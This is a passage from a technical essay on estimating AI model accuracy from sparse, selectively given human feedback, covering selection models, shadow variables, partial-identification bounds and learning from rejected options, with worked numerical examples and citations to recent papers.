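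The best-known selection model, which the economist James Heckman proposed in 1979, treats each user's satisfaction and willingness to respond as a pair. It assumes that both follow a bell curve and may be correlated. The analyst sees satisfaction only for users whose willingness passes a threshold. If users rate on a fine scale, selection distorts the shape of the observed ratings, and the analyst can use the model to infer the correlation from the distortion. But the ratings might have that shape simply because satisfaction doesn't follow a bell curve. With only thumbs-up and thumbs-down, there is no shape to examine, so the model still has three unknowns and two equations. The analyst then needs further information, such as recorded features of the users.

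An **instrument** changes whether people respond but has no effect on the quality of the replies. For example, a company could show a pop-up request for a rating in a randomly chosen 1,000 chats and compare them with 1,000 ordinary ones. Suppose the pop-up raises every user's response rate by five percentage points. If 80% of replies are good, the company gets 50 thumbs-up instead of 10, and 30 thumbs-down instead of 20. That is 40 extra thumbs-up and 10 extra thumbs-down, so 80% of the extra ratings are positive, which matches the true share of good replies. If only a third of replies are good, there are two extra thumbs-down for every extra thumbs-up.

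Even with a randomised pop-up, the analyst needs an assumption about how it affects satisfied and dissatisfied users. If it triples everyone's response rate instead of adding five points, the company gets 30 thumbs-up and 60 thumbs-down under both explanations and learns nothing about k. Selection by obviousness adds another difficulty, because a pop-up or a payment can make a reviewer more willing to respond but can't give her knowledge she lacks, so the dermatologist still won't reject "heart attack".

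**A shadow variable.** This is a proxy for the outcome that the analyst observes for every item, and that is unrelated to missingness once the true outcome and any recorded covariates are known. In the chatbot case it might be the verdict of an automated judge that reads all 1,000 replies. Suppose the judge approves 90% of the replies with a thumbs-up and 30% of those with a thumbs-down. If its verdict has nothing to do with who responds, these rates also hold for all good replies and all bad ones. The judge's overall approval rate must then be

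0.9 × share good + 0.3 × share bad,

which is 78% if 80% of replies are good, and 50% if a third are. The analyst can see which is closer to the truth by running the judge on everything. The judge doesn't have to be accurate, because she can correct for error rates that she knows.

Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen developed the general theory. A two-valued shadow variable is enough for a two-valued outcome, according to *On Varieties of Doubly Robust Estimators Under Missingness Not at Random* (2015). Continuous outcomes need at least one continuous shadow variable and further conditions. The main technical requirement, completeness, roughly means that the shadow variable distinguishes every value of the outcome from every other. Here it only requires the judge's two approval rates to differ. Chen and colleagues drop completeness but still assume that the shadow variable is unrelated to missingness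 given the outcome. Their "weak" shadow variables give a range of answers instead of one.

That assumption fails when users complain only about obvious errors. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 replies are good, 100 contain blatant errors and 300 contain subtle ones. Users complain about a fifth of the blatant errors and none of the subtle ones, so the company still gets 20 thumbs-down, and 10 of the 600 good replies still get a thumbs-up. The judge approves 90% of the good replies, 30% of those with blatant errors and 80% of those with subtle ones, which is 810 replies in all. The analyst sees approval rates of 90% and 30% on the rated replies and 81% overall, and calculates that (0.81 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 85% of the replies are good, when only 60% are. Her estimate is too high because the judge and the users notice the same errors, so the judge is more likely to reject a bad reply that drew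 a complaint than one that didn't.

**A random follow-up sample.** The company can draw 100 of the 970 unrated replies at random and pay someone to check them all. The checker should find about 81 good replies if 80% of all replies are good, and about 33 if a third are, so a sample of 100 is easily enough to tell the two cases apart. This works regardless of why users respond, provided that the draw is random, every drawn reply gets a verdict, and the verdicts are right. In the example with subtle errors, a checker who misses all of those errors would approve about 92% of the unrated replies, although only 61% are good. For rejected options, drawing the questions at random is not enough if the reviewer can still choose which option to reject.

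Prediction-powered inference also takes this route. It is a family of methods that combine a small set of human labels with a model's predictions for every item, and Chen and colleagues point out that it assumes the labelled items are a random subset. For estimating correctness, this route seems much safer than the other three, because the company controls the random draw, while the others rely on assumptions about people's behaviour.

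### Recent corrections for AI evaluation

Several recent papers offer corrections for missing human judgments. Whether they help against selection by obviousness depends on which outside information they use.

Zeng, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation*, study a standard method called the doubly robust estimator. It predicts a score for every item from recorded features, and then corrects the average of the predictions using the items that people did score:

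estimate = average of [ μ(x) + R × (Y − μ(x))/π(x) ].

Here μ(x) is the predicted score for an item with features x, π(x) is the predicted chance that someone scores it, and R is 1 if someone scored it and 0 otherwise. "Doubly robust" means the estimate is right in large samples if either prediction model is right. In one of their simulations, the mean squared error was about 0.06 when at least one model was right and 2.6 when both were wrong.

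This robustness doesn't extend to selection on the outcome. The identifying assumptions are that scores are missing at random given the recorded features and that every item has some chance of getting a score. A second version also lets missingness depend on the earlier conversation, including earlier scores. If the only data are the 30 ratings in the chatbot example, the formula predicts 1/3 for every reply and the corrections cancel, so the estimate is 1/3 whichever explanation is true.

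Zeng and colleagues tested the method on 81,937 messages from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations with human annotations for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They hid annotations according to the language, the speaker's role and a numerical summary of the text. Ignoring the missing annotations gave biased averages, and the method mostly brought them closer to the truth. But the method used the same features that determined which annotations were hidden, so the test could not show what happens when the assumption fails.

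A detailed enough summary of the text could in principle satisfy the assumption, but the second condition would then fail. The full text of a question and its answer determines whether the answer is right, so once the model accounts for that text, correctness can have no further influence on who responds. But some errors have almost no chance of drawing a complaint, so the prediction model would have to learn what subtle errors look like from examples of blatant ones. Zeng and colleagues recognise that unrecorded factors may matter, and recommend checking how strong such a factor would have to be to change the conclusion.

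Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) make a stronger claim in *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, reporting that their method for evaluating classifiers with missing test labels is generally correct "even in the MNAR regime". The method, multiple imputation, fills in each missing label at random, using a probability that the label is positive, and then computes accuracy or another metric on the completed data. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of plausible values for the metric.

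The method requires the probability of a positive label given the item's features *and given that the label is missing*. Dervovic and Cashmore get their probabilities from a calibrator, a model that turns a classifier's scores into realistic probabilities. They fit it on held-out training data with no missing labels, so it estimates the probability for items in general. The two probabilities are equal if labels are missing at random given the features, but can differ otherwise.

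To test the method, Dervovic and Cashmore hid up to 30% of the test labels in six datasets. For the missing-not-at-random (MNAR) tests, they varied the share of positives among the hidden labels from 10% to 90%. All methods did worse in these tests than when labels were hidden at random. Their method still beat an analysis of only the remaining labels on most metrics, but not on recall, the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. When few of the hidden labels were positive, the calibrator's probabilities were too high, as one would expect.

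These results are good partly because the conditions were favourable. At least 70% of the test labels remained, compared with 3% in the chatbot example. The calibrator also learned from a random, fully labelled sample of the same population. Like a random follow-up, such a sample provides outside information that an analyst can use to estimate accuracy directly.

Selection by obviousness causes errors even with such a calibrator. Suppose 1,000 answers have the same calibrator score, 700 of them are right, and reviewers label only the 100 blatant errors. The calibrator's 30% error rate is correct for all 1,000 answers, but the method applies it to the 900 unlabeled ones and marks about 270 as wrong when only 200 are. It estimates the accuracy at 63% instead of 70%, so this time the bias makes the model look worse than it is. Dervovic and Cashmore prove that their method tolerates calibrator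 errors that average out, but the errors here all go in the same direction. If the company can fit the calibrator only on selected labels, even the overall 30% will be wrong.

Off-policy evaluation uses records made under an old decision rule to estimate how well a new one would perform. The records contain a sequence of situations, actions and rewards, where a reward is a score for how well a step went. *Off-Policy Evaluation under Nonignorable Missing Data* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) showed that these estimates can be biased when missingness is informative. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026) allows missingness to depend on the outcome itself and uses the next situation as a shadow variable. For example, a patient who feels too ill to fill in a questionnaire leaves the reward blank, but the hospital still records her next blood test.

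Their method finds a "bridge function", a score based on the next situation. For each value of the true reward, the score's average equals that value. For the automated judge above, the score is 7/6 for each reply it approves and −1/2 for each one it rejects. Good replies then average 0.9 × 7/6 − 0.1 × 1/2 = 1, and bad ones average 0.3 × 7/6 − 0.7 × 1/2 = 0. If the judge approves 78% of all replies, the overall average is 0.8, which is the correct share of good replies. The analyst can work out these scores from the rated replies alone and then apply them to the unrated ones.

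The next situation must meet the assumptions for a classical shadow variable. It must carry information about the reward, but once the reward, the current situation and the action are known, it must carry no information about whether someone recorded the reward. Every reward must have some chance of being recorded and some chance of being missing. Completeness must also hold. If rewards and situations take finitely many values, completeness requires at least as many distinguishable next situations as reward levels.

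Wei and colleagues tested the method on 13,943 intensive-care patients with sepsis, hiding between 20% and 80% of the rewards depending on their values. With 20% hidden, the estimated value of a treatment policy was off by 0.05, compared with 1.59 for a method that ignored the selection. With 80% hidden, their slides give errors of 2.66 for the method and 9.44 for the one that ignored the selection. The method therefore improved the estimates when rewards were missing not at random (MNAR), but the shadow variable was unusually strong. The reward was the change in a standard score of organ failure, and the recorded situations include that score, so the missing reward can nearly be worked out from the next situation.

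In a chatbot log, the natural "next situation" is the user's next message. Whether it works as a shadow variable depends on what the company wants to measure. If the outcome is the user's satisfaction, the assumption may be reasonable, since a dissatisfied user might rephrase the question whether or not she also clicks thumbs-down. If the outcome is correctness, selection by obviousness breaks the assumption, as it did for the automated judge. A user who notices an error is more likely both to complain and to rephrase, while one who doesn't notice carries on as if the reply were right. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved factors may influence what gets recorded, and they leave it to future work to analyze how much this could change the estimates.

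## Theory: bounds on accuracy when the selection rule is unknown

An analyst who doesn't know how overseers select errors can still work out the best and worst cases that fit her data and report the range between them. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, called partial identification, in which the data and assumptions determine a range for a quantity instead of a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes the core of this approach as a careful study of what increasingly strong assumptions add, so that readers can see how much of a conclusion comes from the data and how much from each assumption.

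### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose users rate 5% of a chatbot's replies, and 60% of those ratings are thumbs-up. The share of all replies that are good could then be anywhere from 3%, if every unrated reply is bad, to 98%, if every unrated reply is good. This range is 95 points wide, the same as the share of replies without a rating. Manski showed that for ratings from 1 to M, the range for the average is (M−1) times the missing share, a result Chen and colleagues rederive. At the same response rate, an average on a five-star scale is therefore uncertain by 3.8 stars out of a possible 4. These bounds are sharp: every value inside them fits the data, so no method can narrow them without further information.

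*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that Cochran tried such bounds in 1953 for surveys with missing answers and gave up on them because the results were often very conservative. The bounds are more useful when most people respond. With an 80% response rate, they span 20 percentage points, which is narrow enough to answer some questions. Users rate far fewer than 80% of chatbot responses, so the bounds there are much wider.

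Rejected options give slightly worse bounds. Suppose overseers rejected the model's answer on 3% of four-option questions, which the usual formula converts to an estimated error of 9%. If overseers never reject a right answer, the model was wrong on those 3%. On the other 97%, the overseer rejected a different option, so the model may have been right or may have picked a wrong option that the overseer didn't reject. The true error rate could therefore be anything from 3% to 100%, even though the model's apparent accuracy is 91%.

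### Assuming that obvious errors come first

The true error rate equals the estimated rate divided by the reveal ratio ρ, so any bound on ρ also bounds the true error rate. The mildest useful assumption is that overseers reject more plausible distractors less often and the model picks them more often. The covariance between rejections and errors then can't be positive, so ρ is at most 1.

Under this assumption the estimated accuracy is an upper bound. In the example, the model's true accuracy is at most 91%. The lower limit on its true error rate has risen from 3% to 9%, but the upper limit is still 100%. An analyst could therefore use the result to show that the model fails a requirement of 95% accuracy, but never to show that a model passes an accuracy requirement.

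The assumption is also less safe for specialists such as the pharmacist, whose ratio could be above 1. The true accuracy would then be higher than the estimate.

### Limiting how far selection departs from uniform

To get an upper limit on the error, the analyst has to limit how rarely overseers reveal the options that the model picks. Let Γ be the largest factor by which selection may depart from uniform. With four options, a uniform overseer reveals each distractor a third of the time. If Γ is 2, the actual chance may be anything from a sixth to two thirds, whatever the model answered. In general,

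1/(Γ(K−1)) ≤ r_j ≤ Γ/(K−1),

where r_j is the chance that the overseer reveals distractor j. Since ρ is K−1 times a weighted average of these chances, it must lie between 1/Γ and Γ. Therefore

estimate/Γ ≤ true error ≤ Γ × estimate.

The table applies this to two models with estimated error rates of 9% and 30%.

| Γ | True error if the estimate is 9% | True error if the estimate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
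| 1 | 9% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 6–13.5% | 20–45% |
| 2 | 4.5–18% | 15–60% |
| 3 | 3–27% | 10–90% |

An overseer can always reach the upper ends by neglecting one distractor by the full factor Γ and spreading the remainder over the others. The lower ends are slightly too low once Γ exceeds 2, because an overseer who favours one distractor must still give each of the others its minimum share. Accounting for this raises the 3% in the last row to 3.9%.

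A conclusion's breakdown value is how large Γ can get before the conclusion fails. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) credits Horowitz and Manski (1995) with the first formal definition, and cites Kline and Santos (2013) for a version based on relaxing "missing at random". The claim that the first model's error is below 20% holds as long as 9% × Γ is below 20%, so its breakdown value is 20/9, or about 2.2.

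The claim that the first model is better than the second is more fragile. In the worst case, overseers miss as many of the first model's errors as Γ allows and catch as many of the second's. The two ranges meet when 9% × Γ equals 30%/Γ, at Γ = √(30/9), or about 1.8. These are the estimates for models A and B in the earlier example, where A looked better but was worse. A's ratio was 0.3, which departs from uniform by a factor of 3.3, so an analyst who allowed for a factor of only 1.8 would have ranked them wrongly.

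If we also assume that ρ is at most 1 for both models, the second model's error cannot be below 30%, which raises this breakdown value to 3.3. But B's ratio was 1.5, so an assumed direction that seems safe for one model may not hold for its competitor.

Γ can limit every option or only ρ. In the earlier worked example, the overseers revealed the most plausible distractor 9% of the time instead of 33%, so limiting every option would require a Γ of 3.7. Their ρ was 0.54, so limiting only ρ requires a Γ of 1.9. Limiting only ρ assumes less and gives the same range. It also allows for an overseer such as the dermatologist, who never rejects "heart attack". Limiting every option would exclude her at any finite Γ, even though her ρ may be well above zero if the model also makes other errors.

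### Rosenbaum's and Tan's models

Statisticians developed this kind of analysis for observational studies, in which an unrecorded trait may influence both who gets a treatment and how well they do. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) traces it to a dispute about smoking. Fisher had suggested in 1958 that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues calculated in 1959 that such a predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the whole link. In the terms used above, the conclusion that smoking causes lung cancer had a breakdown value of 9. Few people thought so large a difference likely, which strengthened the case against smoking.

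Rosenbaum's later model compares two people who are alike in every recorded respect and lets their odds of treatment differ by at most a factor Γ. Tan's marginal sensitivity model (2006) compares each person's odds with the odds implied by the recorded traits alone, and limits the difference to a factor Λ. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) explains that this form suits estimators that weight each observation by one over its chance of selection. Neither limit requires a theory of how the unrecorded trait works, a point that *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021) makes about Tan's model. This matters here because nobody has a good formula for how obvious an error is.

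Zhao and colleagues state Tan's model for missing data. The model assumes that the odds of observing an outcome, given its value y and the recorded features x, are within a factor Λ of the odds given x alone. Λ = 1 means the data are missing at random, and an infinite Λ gives the no-assumption bounds.

Rosenbaum's and Tan's models give different ranges for the same parameter value. In the example of 1,000 replies, 10 got a thumbs-up and 20 got a thumbs-down. If the odds of rating a reply differ between satisfied and dissatisfied users by at most a factor of 2, as in Rosenbaum's model, between 20% and 50% of the replies are good. Under Tan's model with Λ = 2, the range is 17% to 66%. It is wider because each group's odds may differ from the average by a factor of 2 in opposite directions, so the two groups may differ from each other by up to a factor of 4. The Γ for rejected options resembles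 Tan's Λ because it compares each option's chance with a fixed baseline of 1/(K−1), but it limits probabilities rather than odds. Readers therefore need to know which comparison "a sensitivity parameter of 2" refers to.

### Adding sampling error

None of these ranges includes the sampling error that comes from having limited data. Zhao and colleagues account for it with a percentile bootstrap. They draw many new samples of the same size from the data, with replacement, and compute the range for each one. The 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lower ends to the 97.5th percentile of the upper ends. In large samples, at least 95% of such intervals contain the entire range of values that the assumption allows.

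For rejected options, 30 hits on 1,000 questions give a usual 95% interval of about 6% to 12% for the estimated error. Including this sampling uncertainty widens the range for the true error at Γ = 2 from 4.5–18% to about 3–24%. It also lowers the breakdown value of the claim "error below 20%" from 2.2 to about 1.6. With 100,000 questions the breakdown value would be 2.15, and no amount of data would raise it above 2.22.

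### Language-model scores as weak shadow variables

A company with only a few ratings usually still has the text of every conversation. Chen and colleagues score all of it with language models and treat the scores as weak shadow variables. The scores don't need to satisfy completeness, but they still need to satisfy what Chen and colleagues call exclusion, the assumption that a score is unrelated to who responds once the true rating and any recorded covariates are known.

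The method turns the problem into a linear program, which finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. The unknowns are w(y), the number of unrated items of quality y for each rated one. Without scores, the only constraint is that the unrated items add up to the right total, and the solution puts them all at the top or all at the bottom of the scale. With scores, the totals must match separately for every score f:

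Σ_y α(f, y) × w(y) = β(f).

Here α(f, y) is the share of items with score f and a recorded rating y, and β(f) is the share with score f and no rating.

Even a crude score can narrow the bounds substantially. Suppose users rate 30 replies on a scale from 1 to 3, ten at each level. An automated judge approves one of the replies rated 1, three of those rated 2 and nine of those rated 3. It also approves half of the unrated replies. Without the judge, the average quality of the unrated replies could be anything from 1 to 3. With the judge, the unrated replies could be half 1s and half 3s, for an average of 2, or two thirds 2s and one third 3s, for an average of 2.33. Every other mixture consistent with the judge's approval rates gives an average between these two, so a yes-or-no verdict cuts the range from 2 points to a third of a point.

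Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service dialogues from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. Human annotators had rated every dialogue from 1 to 5, which gave a true average for comparison. A language model simulated the customers' decisions about whether to respond by taking on one of 2,000 written personas and reporting how likely that person would be to leave a rating. Other prompts then had a language model score each dialogue as the customer, a typical customer or a neutral service auditor.

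Using the scores cut the average width of the range by about 89%, from 2.05 points to 0.23. The midpoint of the range was off by 0.06 on average, an error around 41% smaller than that of standard methods for data missing not at random. The scores correlated only weakly with the true ratings (rank correlations of 0.29 to 0.39). Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved gave the narrowest ranges, 0.16 on average, and auditor prompts did better than prompts that imitated the customer.

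The reduction is impressive, but the setting was fairly easy. A width of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 5 implies that about half of the simulated customers responded, compared with a few percent of users in the chatbot examples. The outcome was also satisfaction as judged by annotators, rather than whether an answer was correct. A narrow range is useful only if it contains the truth, which depends on whether the exclusion assumption holds.

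### When the judge and the reviewers miss the same errors

Exclusion can't be tested on ordinary feedback, because the true ratings of non-responders are missing, but Chen and colleagues could check it in the simulation. Among dialogues with the same true rating, the chance of a response differed by less than 4.5 percentage points between scores. A formal test still rejected exclusion in about a quarter of the model combinations, and in almost half of those where GPT-5.4-mini played the customers. They conclude that the departures were modest, which seems fair for simulated customers rating a service.

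In the JD.com simulation, a gap of 4.5 points around a response rate of one half means that the odds of a response differed by only about a fifth. Selection by obviousness could produce much larger departures. In the earlier example, the automated judge and the users both tended to miss subtle errors. Among the bad replies that the judge approved, 44 drew no complaint for every one that did. Among those it rejected, the ratio was about 8 to one. The odds of a complaint therefore differed more than fivefold between two groups of equally wrong replies.

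Chen and colleagues provide a sensitivity analysis for such cases, in which the odds of non-response for each score can differ from the average for that rating by a chosen factor. In the example, the factor would have to be about 2.3 to allow for the actual non-response. The share of good replies could then be anywhere from 47% to 98%. This range includes the true 60% and is much narrower than the no-assumption range of 1% to 98%, but it is still too wide to show whether the chatbot is reliable.

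Treating subtle errors as a separate rating level would not fix the method. Exclusion might then hold, but the linear program requires some chance of a response at every level, and users in this example never complain about subtle errors. Chen and colleagues recommend factual, impersonal prompts, because a score that reflects the customer's personality may also reflect her habit of leaving reviews. That advice addresses a different problem, since a factual judge can still miss the same errors as the reviewers.

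Adding judges doesn't help if they may share those blind spots. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study panels of language models that label items whose true class nobody observes. If the models' errors may depend on one another in any way, any pattern of votes is compatible with any true share of positive items from 0% to 100%. Requiring that truly positive items get at least as many positive votes as the others doesn't narrow this range, because votes unrelated to the truth also satisfy that condition. Outside evidence about the models' error rates does narrow it.

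### Algorithms judged on selected outcomes

Banks and courts have an older version of this problem. A bank learns whether an applicant will default only if it grants her the loan, and a court learns whether a defendant will miss a hearing only if a judge releases him. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) develops bounds on the accuracy of algorithms in such settings.

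They put limits on the outcomes directly instead of on how people select cases. Their main assumption is that, among cases with the same recorded features, the unobserved ones are between Γ_low and Γ_high times as likely to have the outcome as the observed ones. They argue that analysts may find this easier to judge than the private reasons behind a past decision, and show that Rosenbaum's and Tan's models each imply limits of this form. Suppose reviewers check 5% of an AI's answers and find 10% of those wrong. If unchecked answers are between half and twice as likely to be wrong, the overall error rate is between 5.25% and 19.5%.

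Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which funded about a third of them. Among funded loans, a credit score's mean squared error was 24% higher for applicants below the median income than for those above it. Selection could account for this gap only if unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as funded ones with the same recorded features. Judging whether that is plausible requires knowledge of the loan market. The gap also depended on the measure, since the score ranked applicants by risk about equally well in both income groups, even with no allowance for selection.

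Two other sources of bounds in their framework carry over to AI feedback. One is a proxy outcome that agrees with the true outcome as often in unobserved cases as in observed ones. If an automated judge flags 10% of unchecked answers as wrong and its verdicts are right 95% of the time, the true error rate among them is between 5% and 15%. But shared blind spots violate this assumption too. In the example with subtle errors, the judge is correct on 77% of the rated replies but only 67% of the unrated ones.

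The other source is random assignment to decision makers who differ in how much they select. Suppose a company assigns answers to reviewers at random, and one reviewer checks 80% of her queue and finds errors in 8% of the whole queue. The error rate in her queue is between 8% and 28%. Since her queue is a random sample, that range applies to all the answers, however little her colleagues check. The most diligent reviewer can narrow the bounds more than a large volume of volunteered feedback, if she can recognise the errors in what she checks.

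### An upper bound for medical prediction models

In hospital data, selection determines which patients are included at all. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, estimate how badly a model built on one hospital's patients might perform in a wider population. They use population statistics instead of sensitivity parameters, which they argue are ad hoc and can make bounds too loose.

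Their method assumes that certain variables, such as income and insurance, determine who enters the data. The analyst knows the full population distribution of some of these, and only averages and variances for the rest. The upper bound on the expected loss is an average over the hospital's patients of

w × φ × loss.

The weight w corrects for the variables whose distribution is known. It equals a group's share of the population divided by its share of the hospital's patients. The factor φ covers the remaining variables. For each patient, it is calculated using whichever values of those variables would make a record like hers most common.

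Liu and colleagues tested the bound by simulating selection in All of Us, a large US health database. The bound was valid in 97% of the tests, compared with 82% for the next best method, and on average it exceeded the true loss only slightly. They also used real records from a Boston hospital to predict hypertension and diabetes in the wider All of Us population, and the performance estimates were close to the true values.

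The bound assumes that selection is independent of the patient's features and outcome once the selection variables are known. This may be reasonable for hospital admissions, but it fails for reviewers who choose what to reject by looking at the answer, unless the analyst records how obvious each error is. Even then, the method requires every kind of case in the population to have some chance of appearing in the data, and errors that no reviewer notices cannot appear.

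### Choosing a value for Γ

An analyst can use breakdown values to see how much selection a conclusion can withstand, but she still has to decide how much is likely. *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023) lists the difficulty of defining a plausible range for the parameter as a weakness of methods based on Tan's model.

The most direct evidence comes from questions with known answers. The analyst gives these questions to the same overseers, lets them reject whichever of the models' answers they like, and calculates ρ for each model. Only the model's errors count, so this takes many questions. If a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 four-option questions and overseers reject its answer on 17 of those 100, ρ is about 0.5, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. A cautious analyst would then use a Γ of more than 3.

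Where there is no answer key, the analyst can use a random audit, like the follow-up sample described earlier. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) describes a two-stage design in which a language model rates every item and people rate a subset selected with defined probabilities. The analyst can then divide the error rate from volunteered feedback by the audited one to get a ρ to use in months without an audit.

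An audit can calibrate an automated judge in the same way. Suppose the judge flags 9% of answers as wrong, and the audit shows that it catches at least half of all errors and passes at least 95% of correct answers. The bounds in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* then put the true error rate between about 4% and 18%, even if the judge's mistakes follow no known pattern.

An analyst without any verified answers can use recorded variables to judge how much an unrecorded one might matter. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) leaves out observed variables to see how much they matter, and compares the result with the breakdown point. In the earlier example, users gave feedback on 2% of medical replies and 6% of legal ones. An analyst who hid the topic would see a single rate of 4%, and the odds of feedback on medical replies would be off by a factor of about 2. She might then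 ask whether an error's obviousness matters more than its topic. It probably matters much more when reviewers can't recognise subtle errors at all, but she couldn't estimate how much more from the recorded variables.

Applying Γ to a new model also requires judgement. In the earlier example of three successive models, the reveal ratio fell from 0.9 to 0.2. Calibrating on the first model would suggest a Γ of 1.1 and an upper limit of about 0.7% on the last model's error rate, which was actually 3%. The same problem arises in moving from easy questions to hard ones, because complementary labels are most valuable on questions that nobody can answer, and overseers can't be calibrated on those.

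## Theory: what a classifier can learn from selected rejections

Developers also use rejections as training data, and selection can mislead a classifier just as it misleads an accuracy estimate. But a classifier has an advantage over a simple tally of rejections because it also processes the items themselves. If two photographs look alike and overseers rule out a different option for each, training can combine the information from both rejections. How much this helps depends on how overseers choose what to reject and what the developer knows about those choices.

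### From class probabilities to rejection probabilities

Yu and colleagues describe overseers' habits with a transition matrix Q, in which the entry Q_kj is the probability that an overseer reveals option j when option k is correct. With three options it might look like this:

| Correct option | Reveals 1 | Reveals 2 | Reveals 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 30% | 0 | 70% |
| 3 | 60% | 40% | 0 |

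If p_k is the probability that item x belongs to class k, the chance that an overseer reveals option j is

Pr(Ȳ = j | x) = Σ_k p_k Q_kj.

Suppose among items with a certain appearance, 50% belong to class 1, 40% to class 2 and 10% to class 3. Overseers then reject class 1 on 18% of these items, class 2 on 14% and class 3 on 68%. A developer who assumes uniform selection would choose class 2, because overseers reject it least. A developer who knows Q can recover the 50%, 40% and 10% by solving three equations in three unknowns. This works whenever Q is invertible, meaning that different class probabilities always lead to different rejection probabilities.

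Yu and colleagues build the calculation into training, a method now known as forward correction. The network outputs class probabilities g_k(x), and an extra layer multiplies them by the matrix to predict which option the overseer rejected. If she rejected option j, the loss is

−log Σ_k Q_kj g_k(x).

They prove that if Q is invertible, minimising the average of this loss gives the same classifier as training on ordinary labels, given unlimited data and a flexible enough network. After training, the developer removes the extra layer and uses the class probabilities.

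To estimate Q, the developer correctly labels five or ten easy items from each class. If an item certainly belongs to class 1, the rejections of items like it follow the first row of Q.

The same inversion can correct an accuracy estimate. The analyst tabulates how often the model answered class a while the overseer revealed class j. If the overseer's choice depends only on the true class, as both corrections require, this table equals the original table of answers against true classes multiplied by Q. Multiplying by the inverse of Q recovers the original table, and its diagonal entries add up to the model's accuracy.

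### When selection varies within a class

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish wolves, huskies and buses. Half of the animal photographs are clear, and on those the overseers reject the other animal and the bus equally often. The other half are hard, and on those they always choose "not a bus". On photographs of buses they reject each animal half the time. Averaged over each class, the transition matrix is:

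| Correct option | Reveals wolf | Reveals husky | Reveals bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Husky | 25% | 0 | 75% |
| Bus | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Although this matrix is invertible, the loss on a hard photograph is −log(0.75 × (g_wolf + g_husky)), which depends only on the sum of the two probabilities. A classifier that calls every hard wolf a husky therefore fits the rejections as well as one that gets them all right, however many labels the developer collects.

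The classifier may still get hard photographs right by generalising from the clear ones, but the rejections can't be used to check whether it does. Estimating Q from the clear photographs makes the problem harder to notice, because overseers choose evenly on those and the estimate would be the uniform matrix.

### Selected completely at random

Wang, Ishida and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited*, avoid both the uniform selection assumption and the need for correctly labelled items. They let overseers reject any number of options per item, including none, and assume that

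Pr(an overseer rejects k | item x, k is wrong) = c_k.

Under the selected-completely-at-random assumption, the constant c_k may differ between options but not between items. For example, overseers might reject "ringworm" on a random 60% of the cases where it is wrong and "heart attack" on a random 5% of the cases that aren't heart attacks.

The task then splits into one yes-or-no problem per option. In each, the rejections supply known negatives and all other items are unlabelled, which is why the literature calls it negative-unlabelled learning. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients had a heart attack, and overseers marked 320 of the other 800 "not a heart attack". The 680 unmarked patients are a mixture of 200 heart attacks and 480 other cases. Under the assumption, the 320 marked patients are typical of those 480. The method can therefore add up the loss from treating all 680 as heart attacks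 and subtract 480 times the average loss from treating a marked patient as one. The difference is the loss on the 200 real heart attacks, although nobody has identified a single one of them. Per patient, the full formula is

0.68 × (average loss if unmarked patients are positives) − 0.48 × (average loss if marked patients are positives) + 0.80 × (average loss if marked patients are negatives).

The developer must know that 20% of patients had heart attacks, or estimate this share by also assuming, roughly, that some kinds of patient never have one. Wang, Ishida and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier approaches the best possible one as data accumulate. The subtraction led neural networks to overfit, so the researchers take the absolute value of the part that could become negative, which adds a bias that disappears in large samples.

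The assumption fails when overseers choose which errors to mark by how obvious they are. Suppose 500 of the 800 other patients have rashes and 300 have chest conditions such as aortic dissection. The overseers mark 320 of the rashes and none of the chest conditions. The formula then subtracts 480 rash patients from the unmarked group, which contains only 180. This leaves 200 heart attacks, 300 other chest conditions and *minus* 300 rashes. The classifier therefore treats the 300 other chest conditions as heart attacks. Because no patient with chest pain serves as a negative example, it learns to tell chest pain from a rash, which the dermatologist could already do.

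Wang, Ishida and colleagues also tested the method on labels from human annotators, and they acknowledge that the way people chose those labels was too complex for any of these assumptions, including their own, to describe.

### Rejections as candidate sets

Another approach replaces each rejection with the set of options that remain, so "not D" becomes {A, B, C}. It doesn't require a model of how overseers choose. Researchers call learning from such candidate sets partial-label or superset learning. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, applied it to television scenes in which the script lists the characters present but doesn't match the names to the faces.

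Their central quantity is the ambiguity degree, written here as γ, which is the highest probability, over all items and wrong options, that a wrong option stays in the candidate set. When overseers reject one wrong option per item, γ is 1 minus the lowest probability that they reveal a given wrong option. If each item has four options and overseers choose uniformly among the three wrong ones, γ is 2/3 (about 0.67), the lowest possible value when three options remain. In the earlier worked example, overseers revealed the most plausible wrong option 9% of the time, so γ is 0.91.

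A classifier's answer falls outside the candidate set exactly when the overseer rejected it, which is what the accuracy estimator counts as a hit. Cour and colleagues prove that

hit rate ≤ true error ≤ hit rate/(1−γ).

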